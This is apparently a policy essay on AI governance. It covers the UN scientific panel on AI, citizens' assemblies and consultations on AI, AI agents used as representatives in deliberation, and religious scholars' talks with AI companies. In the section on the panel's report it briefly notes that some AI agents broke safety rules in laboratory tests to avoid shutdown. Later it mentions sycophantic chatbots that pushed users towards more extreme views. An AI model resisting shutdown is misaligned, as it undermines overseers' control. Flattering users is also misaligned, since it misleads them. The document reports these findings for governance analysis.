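The members elected two chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, from 37 countries. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, counted the members by where they live and found that more than half are in Europe or North America, including nine in the United States and four in Britain. Eight members are from African countries, but only three live in Africa. Kherroubi Garcia points out that an Ethiopian or Senegalese scientist who moves abroad does not forget home, but that scientist may know less about how hospitals or schools there use AI today.

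The members' disciplines vary less than their countries. Most members are computer scientists or engineers. Kherroubi Garcia found two physicists and one person each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. Four members work mainly for large American technology companies, and the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists posts at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. One of the two Chinese members founded Alibaba's cloud computing business, and the Russian member is a manager at Sberbank, a large bank that develops its own AI models.

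The panel's philosopher is Mark Coeckelbergh of the University of Vienna, who has written a textbook on AI ethics. A few other members work in areas close to ethics, including Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online, and Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, who chairs his country's AI ethics commission. None of the 40 biographies mentions theology, religious studies or a post in a religious organisation. The biographies are only a few lines long and do not reveal anyone's beliefs, but they show that the UN appointed nobody for expertise in religion. The resolution did not call for such expertise. It lists the ethical and cultural implications of AI among the subjects for the dialogue between governments. Religious bodies have mostly worked on these questions through their own initiatives.

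### The preliminary report

The panel first met in March 2026 and had to report by July. Ressa said at the launch briefing that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half. They left wider consultation with outside experts for later, whereas an IPCC draft goes through several rounds of review.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July, that AI was improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. On a set of 2,500 questions that experts had designed to be too hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were handling longer software jobs, with the length doubling every four to seven months by one measure. No known method guarantees that such agents will follow instructions, and in laboratory tests some have broken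 safety rules to avoid being shut down. Developers design most of the safety tests themselves and largely decide which results governments see.

Much of the report is about inequality between countries. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15 per cent. Companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. By a UN count, 118 countries take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI. AI also works poorly in most of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

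The panel also gives examples of benefits and tries to explain them. In India, AI helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening saved thousands from blindness because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people it identified.

The panel cites conflicting studies on jobs. One found that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while another, using Danish data, found almost no effect. The panel says it cannot yet predict AI's overall effect on jobs or economic growth, judge how much AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic, or tell which forms of regulation work.

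### Doubts about independence

A week after the launch, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticised the panel for not showing how it protects its independence. The panel's report lists its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not what each gave or on what terms. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the panel has not published its members' financial interests. The resolution requires members to disclose these interests but not to make them public. Four members work for large technology companies, so publishing members' interests seems an easy and sensible precaution.

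Tucker and colleagues also think the panel hid its disagreements. The panel's job includes recording where scientists disagree, but its report mostly presents a broad consensus and notes that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described the report as the minimum that all 40 members could accept. This is useful to a cautious government, but readers cannot tell which more alarming or reassuring claims the members left out, or how many held each view.

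Their complaint that the report puts catastrophic risk ahead of present harms is less convincing. Only two of the report's eight main findings are chiefly about measuring and controlling advanced systems. The others cover matters such as languages, access, disinformation and children's rights.

### A narrow or a broad remit

Suleyman and Schmidt wanted a panel that dealt only with safety and security. Such a panel can work quickly, and computer scientists are well qualified to judge most of the evidence. But the International AI Safety Report already covers much of this, and many governments have other questions. A health minister in a poor country may care more about whether a medical chatbot works in the local language than about the best American model. The UN had good reason to choose the broad list of subjects, but it appointed a panel better suited to safety and security. The members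 can consult outside experts, and will often need to on jobs, schools and mental health.

The panel is also not allowed to recommend policies. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models worldwide, and it lifted the order just before the panel's report came out. A reporter at the launch asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel and damage its ability to provide evidence. He argued that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

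Another reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing the climate problem without getting governments to solve it. That describes the result fairly, but recommendations from scientists probably would not have changed it. Governments had plenty of advice on climate change and mostly disagreed about who should pay.

A better objection is that the panel cannot keep values out of its work even if it tries. The preliminary report states that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, which is in effect a policy recommendation. The members also had to decide how much space each harm deserved, and measurements alone cannot settle whether a child's attachment to a chatbot matters more than a lost job. More philosophers, lawyers or scholars of religion on the panel might notice when it was making such a choice and ask it to explain its reasons, though they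 would not give it the right answer. They could do this without the panel gaining any power to recommend policies.

### The Geneva dialogue and what is due in 2027

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired it. According to the United Nations (2026), governments, companies, campaign groups and individuals had submitted more than 1,500 written comments over six months of consultation. The programme covered the opportunities and effects of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights.

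The panel presented its report on the first day. Guterres named four priorities: safety, red lines (uses of AI that all countries would forbid), capacity and transparency. Participants stressed the need for cooperation based on science, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The meeting did not produce a treaty or any binding commitment, and the resolution required only a summary from the chairs.

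The dialogue combined a stakeholder meeting with a public consultation. It had no role for a representative group of ordinary citizens. Proposals for a global citizens' assembly are meant to fill that gap.

The panel plans briefs on subjects such as child safety and the environment, and is due to present its first comprehensive report at the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The chairs of that meeting have a harder task than López and Tammsaar had, because they must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Those will inform a review of the UN's digital policy in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when governments may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

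## Citizens' assemblies and consultations on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments, universities and companies in several countries have asked members of the public to discuss AI. Most of these exercises were small, and the organisers or the government could usually ignore the result.

### Arguments for and against

Supporters of deliberation mainly argue from legitimacy. They think people should have a say in the choices companies and officials are making about AI, because those choices affect everyone. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research in which people more readily accepted decisions they disliked if they thought the process was fair and inclusive. Critics answer that voters already have representatives, and that nobody elected the 40 people chosen by lottery. This is a good reason not to let an assembly make laws, but a weaker reason to stop it from giving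 advice, since legislators already take advice from unelected lobbyists.

Supporters also argue that ordinary people know things experts do not. A nurse knows what happens on a ward when the software fails, and a warehouse worker knows what it is like to work at a pace set by a program. But this knowledge helps much less in judging whether a very capable system might escape human control, since nobody has everyday experience of that. Citizens can still judge how much of that risk is worth taking, once experts have explained how large it might be.

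A third argument is that assemblies produce informed opinions, whereas polls mostly record first reactions. Recruits in Britain's 2003 debate on GM crops, for example, saw both more benefits and more risks as they learned. But people who have spent four days with experts no longer resemble the public they came from, so a government that follows their advice may face voters who never heard the evidence. Supporters can accept this, since an assembly shows what people might think if they had time to study a question. A sensible government would also want to know current public opinion.

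Opponents say that deliberation is too slow for AI. Organisers need months to recruit members and prepare evidence, and companies may release several new models in that time. Much of the delay comes from governments. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly on Dublin's local government submitted its report in December 2022, according to an answer given in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2023). Departments were still drafting their detailed response in May 2024 (Oireachtas, 2024). A permanent assembly whose members already knew the subject could work faster. Some questions, such as how much danger people will accept in return for better medicine, also change more slowly than the models do.

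A more serious problem is that organisers write the question and pick the experts, so they can steer a group without pressuring its members. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting members choose witnesses, as Danish consensus conferences did, and by having people on opposing sides check the briefing material. Neither precaution helps if the organisers have already ruled out the question members most want to discuss.

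Finally, critics point out that governments can ignore the advice. Binding advice would be hard to defend because assembly members do not answer to voters, so most supporters ask instead for a public promise to reply to each recommendation by a set date. Few of the AI exercises since 2023 have included such a promise.

### The Swiss assembly

In November 2025 the AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents aged 16 or over. Of these, 734 answered a survey about AI, and 177 of those said they could attend for four days. The organisers then chose 40 of the 177 by a lottery that gave better odds to volunteers from underrepresented groups.

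The weighting corrected part of the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44 per cent of survey respondents, 49 per cent of volunteers and 37.5 per cent of the final group. People on the political right were less willing to volunteer and remained slightly underrepresented. Members also voted more regularly than one might expect of a random group, a bias the lottery was not designed to correct.

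The participants met over two weekends. On the first day they heard an introduction to AI and questioned two members of the national parliament. After more hearings on the second day, they grouped their concerns into eight issues, which they cut to five on the third day. On the last day they drafted proposals, voted on them and edited the wording together on a large screen.

Members made 20 proposals. They wanted a new federal office for AI, an independent body to audit how people and companies use it, and a label for work made by humans. They also proposed taxing providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and spending more on sports clubs and theatres so that people would keep meeting each other. They did not want an "all-AI" world, and thought everyone should be free to choose whether to use the technology.

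The earlier survey had found more worry about advanced AI than the assembly's proposals reflect. Sixty-three per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, and slightly fewer were as concerned about job losses. The assembly's opening statement called for limits on AI systems that make decisions by themselves, but no proposal dealt specifically with testing or restricting the most capable models. Members may have thought that Switzerland could do little about American and Chinese companies, or they may have focused on other topics because of the hearings.

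EPFL hosted the assembly but could benefit from one of its proposals. Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, gave the introductory talk and spoke again on the second day. The members later asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as one possible recipient. There is no sign that anyone pushed them towards this. In the survey, 57 per cent of respondents already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Members also gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, but they could hardly judge how experts they never heard might have changed their views. A university with no stake in the funding would have been a better host.

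On average, members reported a more favourable view of AI after the four days. The change was statistically significant, but it was measured with an exit questionnaire that 39 people answered, with no comparison group. No public authority had commissioned the assembly, and the final report mentions no official response.

### Edinburgh's stakeholder meeting

*Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, published by the University of Edinburgh in June 2026, describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" held that spring, not a Scottish citizens' assembly as its headline could suggest. The 99 participants came from government, the health service, finance, universities and civic groups, along with some members of the wider public. They heard from experts and discussed how Britain builds, funds and supervises AI.

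Their recommendations include a legal requirement that companies using Scottish health data show a public benefit, and clearer rules on who is liable when AI contributes to a medical mistake. They also wanted Britain to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. GAIL, the university's generative AI laboratory, commissioned the report and supported this proposal with a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 per cent of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI. A stakeholder meeting can reasonably recommend a citizens' assembly but can't replace one, because some participants work on the plans that randomly selected citizens might question.

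### Ireland's unanswered call

Ireland has held several national citizens' assemblies, so it is a natural place for one on AI. In December 2025 a parliamentary committee on AI recommended an assembly on "Artificial Intelligence, Digitalisation and Technology", RTÉ reported. It was one of 85 recommendations. According to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*, the assembly's purpose would be inclusive public dialogue and democratic input on AI policy and ethics. That remit is extremely broad, and the assembly might spend most of its time deciding what to discuss.

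The committee's chairman, Malcolm Byrne, repeated the recommendation in a debate on 26 February 2026. According to the Oireachtas record (2026), he wanted every part of society to discuss AI's benefits and pitfalls, with a public information campaign so that people could follow the argument. The committee called for an assembly again in its second report, on 9 June. Its vice-chairman, James Geoghegan, argued for one in Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) because AI would affect every sector, earlier assemblies had created momentum for action, and teenagers as young as 13 were worried about their job prospects.

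A committee cannot set up an assembly by itself, because both houses of parliament have to pass a resolution, as the prime minister, Micheál Martin, explained in the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann debate. Question 3* (2025). In practice, the plan therefore needs the government's support. In October 2026 the government chose other ways to deal with AI. Martin planned a cabinet committee that he would chair, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee* (2026), and announced a forum on AI's effects at work, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). On 3 November Geoghegan, whose party is in the government, was still proposing an assembly in The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). This suggests that ministers had not agreed to one.

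### Belgium and Taiwan

The Belgian government commissioned the 60-member citizens' assembly held in early 2024, and the members presented their conclusions to policymakers. But negotiators had settled the main content of the EU AI Act, Europe's most important law on AI, in December 2023, before the assembly first met. It was too late for the members to influence that content, though they could still influence how people thought about AI in Europe.

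Taiwan's digital ministry consulted the public on a narrower question, a few months before parliament legislated on it. Fraudsters were using AI-generated videos of celebrities in online advertisements, and the ministry wanted to know what remedy the public would accept. In March 2024 it sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population. They met online for a day, in small groups with an automated moderator, and strongly supported making platforms responsible for checking advertisers. In July 2024 parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires platforms to verify advertisers and to disclose the use of AI-generated likenesses.

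Fraud was already a major public grievance and the government wanted to act, so the deliberation was probably not the main cause of the law. But the ministry had a bill to write and could use the participants' answers, much as Britain's data regulator had used its citizens' juries in 2019. Tying the deliberation to a bill also kept its agenda narrow. The participants discussed how to control fraudulent advertisements, and nobody asked them whether companies should develop the technology behind the fakes.

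### Exercises run by AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have asked the public how their systems should behave. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. Anthropic later added one of them, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its main models. Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots over a weekend.

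A company can act on such advice much faster than a parliament can, which is an advantage. But these companies chose the questions and decided which answers to use. They asked how a chatbot should treat a controversial subject or whether it should act like a human friend. None of the three exercises let participants decide whether the company should build more powerful models, or how quickly.

### Consultations in three countries

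Open consultations are cheaper than assemblies and can include any number of people, but governments still have to read the replies and act on them. Aaronson and Moreno compared Australia's consultation on responsible AI, Colombia's on an ethical roadmap for AI, and an American one on models whose weights anyone can download. They listed and classified everyone who had replied, then looked at how each government had reached people, what background material it had provided, whether it had tried to attract a broad range of participants, and whether it had shown that it used the comments.

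Colombia gave people just over a week, from 29 January to 6 February 2024, to comment on its draft AI roadmap. The government received 73 replies, more than half of them from academics, and one person complained of having trouble finding the draft. It published the final roadmap six days after the deadline, with the same structure as the draft. Officials told Aaronson and Moreno by email that they had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant contributions, but the roadmap did not show what had changed.

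The American agency received 326 comments, about three quarters of them from individuals. It had asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. Its final report did not show how the comments had affected its conclusions. They may have influenced the agency's decision not to restrict open models for the time being, which many commenters had wanted.

Australia did considerably better. It allowed two months for comments, held meetings online and in person, and published a response that linked public concerns to planned measures. One measure was a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards for risky uses of AI. Aaronson and Moreno still place all three countries at the same level, judging that each informed and consulted people and acknowledged their comments but was not responsive to them. This seems harsh on Australia, since their own account of the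 expert group suggests that the government was responsive.

Their method also measures what governments disclosed more than what they did, since an official might change a paragraph because of a good comment and never record it. But a government that wants people to take part needs to show its reasoning, and most people are already sceptical. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32 per cent of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation. Officials also have reason not to simply do what commenters ask. So few people chose to reply that a government that followed the majority of them might be serving a well-organised minority.

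### Whether discussion changes minds

The best-known controlled test of deliberation took place in Texas in September 2019. James Fishkin of Stanford and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel for a long weekend to discuss divisive subjects such as immigration and health care. They surveyed these voters and a control group of about 840 people who stayed at home. Among Republicans who attended, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Among Democrats who attended, support for giving every newborn child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Each party's supporters also felt more than ten points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The control group changed much less.

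These effects are very large by the standards of political persuasion. However, the weekend combined briefing papers, expert panels, small-group discussion and meeting strangers, so the comparison cannot show which of these mattered. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found in 2003 that members of an Australian citizens' jury changed their minds more while learning about the subject than while discussing it afterwards. If that holds for AI, good briefing material might achieve much of the effect for less money. Discussion would still matter for working out proposals that a group can support.

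A newer experiment concerned AI directly. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, they had to weigh limits on government surveillance against personal ownership of data and two other aims. Each participant went through three procedures in random order, on different subjects:

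- **Direct discussion:** the participant argued with four AI agents that played other people.
- **A representative:** an AI agent interviewed the participant, then spoke for them in a discussion among agents.
- **A single AI:** one system interviewed the participant, considered four mock interviews as well and wrote the budget by itself.

People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after sending a representative, a statistically significant but small difference. Even in the direct discussion, participants never talked to another person. Some of the change in both cases may have had nothing to do with deliberation, because people's answers to an unfamiliar question often vary from one occasion to the next. The study cannot show how much people would have changed their budgets if they had only filled them in twice, because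 every procedure included at least an interview or a discussion.

### Using AI to widen participation

Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, were mainly interested in whether AI representatives could let many more people take part. Enríquez and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. Adding more means paying for more rooms and facilitators. An AI representative could attend hundreds of discussions while the person it represented was at work. It might also handle confidential information that a company could not show to the public.

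Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for a representative and 6.1 for the single AI. The standardised gap between direct discussion and a representative was small (0.24), and the gap between direct discussion and the single AI was medium (0.57). Participants found being represented about as fair as taking part themselves. Some were pleased with how well the agent had put their case, but one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled".

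The same researchers also ran 5,947 simulated discussions to see which agents most influenced the outcome. An agent had more influence over the final budget if it was instructed to write at length, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more than those running on any of four rival models. People who could write better instructions or choose a better model would therefore gain a political advantage over everyone else, which is roughly the inequality that a lottery is supposed to remove. Eighty per cent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

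Agents may also agree too easily. In 1,000 earlier simulations, they wrote rules for large groups of cooperating AI systems, and every discussion ended at the earliest permitted round because the agents had already agreed. The researchers had to switch to fixed budgets to get any lasting conflict. Most observers would be suspicious if a real group of citizens agreed so quickly on such a hard subject.

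With other tools, people still do the arguing themselves. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to translate, summarise thousands of comments, suggest more polite wording and point out agreement that participants have missed. In one experiment they cite, suggested rephrasings improved conversations between political opponents without changing their policy views. In a 2024 study by Google DeepMind researchers, British participants preferred an AI mediator's group statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

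But the tools have serious weaknesses for political use. Language models tend to agree with whoever is using them, and Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which flattering chatbots made people's views more extreme, though people tended to see these chatbots as unbiased. AI summaries leave out minority opinions too often, and can change with the order in which the comments arrive. The French philosopher Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, complains that much of this technology offers "improved surveys rather than deliberative tools", because users post very short comments and hardly interact. His criticism applies more to collecting comments than to translation or note-taking, which could help an ordinary assembly without replacing any of its work.

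### Designs for a global assembly

AI systems built in one country affect people everywhere, so some campaigners want global deliberation. Davies lists five designs for it in *OpenGovHub discussion*.

| Design | Who would take part | Where the results would go |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels, which send delegates | Scientific reports and AI summits |
| Global assembly | A core group chosen by lottery, plus assemblies that communities organise themselves | A public report and a wider cultural campaign |
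| Distributed dialogue | Local groups that follow a common plan | A global summary and local decisions |
| Collective intelligence | Large numbers of people on digital platforms | Companies and governments |
| Commissioning body | Members of existing assemblies, such as those on climate | The institutions those assemblies already advise |

The deliberative review would be the easiest to connect to the United Nations. Citizens could read the UN panel's first full report and tell governments at the New York dialogue in May 2027 what they thought should happen next. The commissioning body would probably be the cheapest, since it would use existing assemblies. A digital platform could reach the most people, but it would miss those without good internet access, and most of its users would be self-selected.

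The core assembly is closest to what people usually imagine, and its precedent is the 2021 Global Assembly on climate change, which had 100 members. Organisers picked 100 points on the map by a lottery weighted by population, and local organisations recruited candidates near each one. The members met online for 68 hours, with interpreters, and presented a declaration at that year's UN climate summit, but governments did not have to respond to it.

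An AI assembly chosen in the same way would have about four American members out of 100, although the United States is home to most of the leading developers. This is fair if everyone in the world should have an equal chance of selection, but the American government could easily dismiss the result, as it dismissed the UN panel. Giving major AI countries more seats might win their attention, but it would repeat the imbalance that the assembly was meant to correct. Davies also asks how to combine findings from groups that used different languages and heard different evidence.

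### A prohibition until the public agrees

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The prohibition would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were among the first to sign, and more than 100,000 people eventually did.

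In its 2023 letter, the institute had asked for a six-month pause. The 2025 statement set no end date and did not explain how to measure either of its conditions. Opponents worry that such a ban would be permanent in practice, because scientists rarely agree about the safety of something nobody has built. Supporters would answer that this lack of agreement is a good reason not to build it yet. The condition about the public is just as hard to apply, since the statement did not specify which public had to agree, or by how much.

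A poll is the simplest way to measure public support. The institute published one with the statement, in which 64 per cent of 2,000 American adults thought superhuman AI should wait until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. This is good evidence that strong public support for building superhuman AI did not exist in the United States in 2025. It is less useful for showing what would count as support later, because people were answering a short question about something most of them had probably never studied.

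They may also have thought it was far away. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared a survey of the company's staff with one of American adults, both from August. Of the staff who replied, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly on how fast it would improve.

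The survey does not show which group is right. Anthropic's staff see models before anyone else does, but they chose to work there and many of them would profit if the forecast came true. The gap still matters for any test of public support, because a person who expects superintelligence in the distant future might approve of developing it in principle but object strongly on learning that developers expected it within a few years. To give informed consent, people need to hear these forecasts and the reasons to doubt them, and an assembly can present both much better than a poll can.

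An assembly alone would be too small to give a reliable answer, though. If 24 of 40 randomly chosen members (60 per cent) voted in favour, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way, so support among an equally well-informed public could be anywhere from 45 to 75 per cent. The margin for a sample of 1,000 is about 3 points. Several assemblies in different places, working from the same evidence, would give a more reliable answer and would show whether one set of organisers had influenced the outcome.

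Ireland's experience suggests following a citizens' assembly with a referendum. Its assembly of 2016–17 recommended allowing abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban in 2018. But in March 2024 voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care, which were based on a later assembly's recommendations but reworded by the government. An informed group can therefore be a poor guide to what the wider public will accept, especially when politicians rewrite its proposals.

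For superintelligence, a government could set the question and the required majority in advance, publish the assemblies' reasons, and then hold a referendum or a vote in parliament. Support across the assemblies, the national vote and repeated polls would be hard to dismiss. If the assemblies said yes but the voters said no, the condition would not be met. This would take at least a year or two, a delay that supporters of a prohibition would probably welcome but developers would not.

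A national referendum would also settle the matter for only one country. Americans could vote to accept a danger that also fell on people in Kenya or Brazil, who would have no vote. A global assembly could report what people elsewhere thought after hearing the evidence. But no existing institution could hold a worldwide referendum, and in many countries people cannot safely argue against their government's view. The most that anyone could establish in the near future is support in the countries where companies are building these systems, along with some evidence of opinion elsewhere.

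## Religious and ethical scholars in the AI debate, 2020 to 2026

In a citizens' assembly, a bishop or a professor of ethics has the same chance of being selected as anyone else. Many religious leaders and scholars think they should have a larger role in decisions about AI, and since 2020 several technology companies have invited them to talks.

### From the Rome Call to *Magnifica Humanitas*

The Vatican began by working with companies. On 28 February 2020 Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president of its Pontifical Academy for Life, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with executives of Microsoft and IBM, the head of the UN's food agency and an Italian minister. The call's six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Under the call, AI "must never be used to exploit people in any way" (Fortune, 2020). AI and Faith, an organisation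 that advises technology companies on ethics, describes the text as the work of experts and not an official document of the academy. The signatories did not appoint anyone to check compliance, so a company could sign without changing its products.

Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics at the Vatican in January 2023, Omnes reported, and Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders signed it in Hiroshima in July 2024. British faith leaders wrote a letter on AI before the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The government's list of summit participants included universities, research institutes and campaign groups, but no religious body.

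In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, which describes intelligence as a gift that is part of how God created people in his own image. It applies the Catholic principle of subsidiarity to decisions about AI, meaning that the smallest body able to deal with a matter should do so. Parents might decide whether a child uses a chatbot for homework, for example, while only governments could agree to ban autonomous weapons. The principle works less well when one body's decision has effects that the others cannot avoid, as when a company releases a dangerous model that anyone can download.

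Pope Leo XIV dealt more directly with power in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) of about 40,000 words presented on 25 May 2026. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, he wants AI to be "disarmed", meaning freed from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern". He also opposes the opaque and one-sided use of algorithms to exercise power. Stanley (2026), in *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections*, notes that Leo called for robust regulation. So in his view, developers should not settle these matters alone, however well they understand the technology.

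Other churches have given their members more practical advice. The handbook of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints allows AI as an aid to learning and teaching, but not as a substitute for divine inspiration, according to the Associated Press' *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, resolved in 2023 to help shape AI rather than react after it had affected churches.

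Most of the official statements are Christian, and the longest are Catholic, partly because the Catholic Church has a central authority that can issue them. Judaism, Hinduism, Buddhism and Sunni Islam have no equivalent of the pope, so more of their contributions come from individual scholars. In 2022 Amana Raquib and colleagues proposed judging AI by the traditional purposes of Islamic law, which include protecting life, intellect and property. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom argued in 2020, from a Buddhist viewpoint, that AI should help relieve suffering. Hindu and Sikh organisations seem to have contributed mainly through joint statements and meetings.

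### The American bishops' task force

American Catholic bishops were lobbying on AI before the encyclical. In June 2025 the chairs of six of their committees wrote to congressional leaders. The Record's *AI offers opportunities, but should be governed by ethical policy framework* quotes them as saying they "are not technical experts", but they claimed a right to speak as pastors responsible for human life and dignity. Their requests included human control of weapons, human oversight of employment decisions and protection for children online.

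On 16 September 2026, about 30 bishops met for two and a half hours with seven technology experts from four companies. The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the meeting followed Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. More than a dozen of the bishops then went to Congress to ask for safety rules. The same day, their conference announced a task force on AI under Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley.

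The task force has eight bishops and three lay consultants, according to Angelus News' *US bishops to discuss AI, migration and Church renewal at fall meeting*. The consultants are a theologian, a philosopher and the director of a university programme on Catholic social thought. The group will train bishops, help Catholic schools teach about AI, lobby, keep talking to companies, and develop a "theology of human dignity for the digital age", as Angelus News' *Young adults, AI, migrants, racial justice and updated pro-life plan* reported in November.

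Cantú compared the new encyclical with *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 letter on industrial labour, which he said had ultimately led to minimum wage laws and social security. He gives the letter too much credit, since unions and secular reformers wanted these too. But it did have some influence through people like John Ryan, an American priest who had studied economics. Ryan used Catholic teaching to argue for a living wage and helped draft Minnesota's minimum wage law of 1913. His example suggests that the task force will need people who can write legislation as well as theology.

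The Pillar's *What's the task for the USCCB's AI task force?* doubts that lobbying will achieve much soon. Charles Camosy, the theologian on the task force, had written that week that AI regulation was "almost unimaginable" in Washington in the near future. The Pillar thinks bishops could have a quicker effect on the Catholic institutions they govern. The bishops also have some influence as investors. In November they adopted guidelines against investing in companies whose AI fails to protect human dignity, although they will have to decide what counts as failing.

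### Anthropic's meetings

In late March 2026, about 15 Christian thinkers of various denominations met staff of Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, told Business Report (2026) that the meeting was the first of a planned series with people from religious and philosophical traditions.

The company wanted advice on "moral formation", the process by which a person develops good character. Claude's developers cannot write a rule for every situation, so they try to train a general disposition to behave well. Their main guide is Claude's constitution, a long document describing the values they want Claude to have. Religious communities have tried to form character for thousands of years, and Green thought some of their methods might also apply to Claude.

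Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who advises the bishops' task force, described her meeting in Business Standard's *To make artificial intelligence morally good, tech cos turn to religion*. Staff first explained their models in plain language, and then the visitors responded. They discussed whether people have souls and whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. Sullivan was impressed by how seriously the company took religion compared with others she had talked to.

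At one point the March participants discussed whether a chatbot could be a "child of God", though Green said that questions about whether AI can feel were not central. According to a participant quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*, some Anthropic staff did not want to rule out that they were creating something to which they owed moral duties, while others found that way of thinking unhelpful.

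By 19 May Anthropic had talked to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes one experiment that came out of the talks. Scholars who work on neuroscience and character had pointed out that people often behave better when they can turn to a mentor who acts as an outside conscience. Anthropic's researchers therefore gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before an action with serious consequences. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, they saw markedly less misbehaviour in several internal tests.

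This is a real result of the consultation, but it is weak evidence that religious advice improves AI. Anthropic published no figures with its account, and its researchers did not yet know whether the reminder's content helped or Claude just benefited from stopping to think. They could find out by giving Claude a version of the tool that returns a neutral message. In addition, the idea came from a session on neuroscience and character, and a secular psychologist might well have suggested it.

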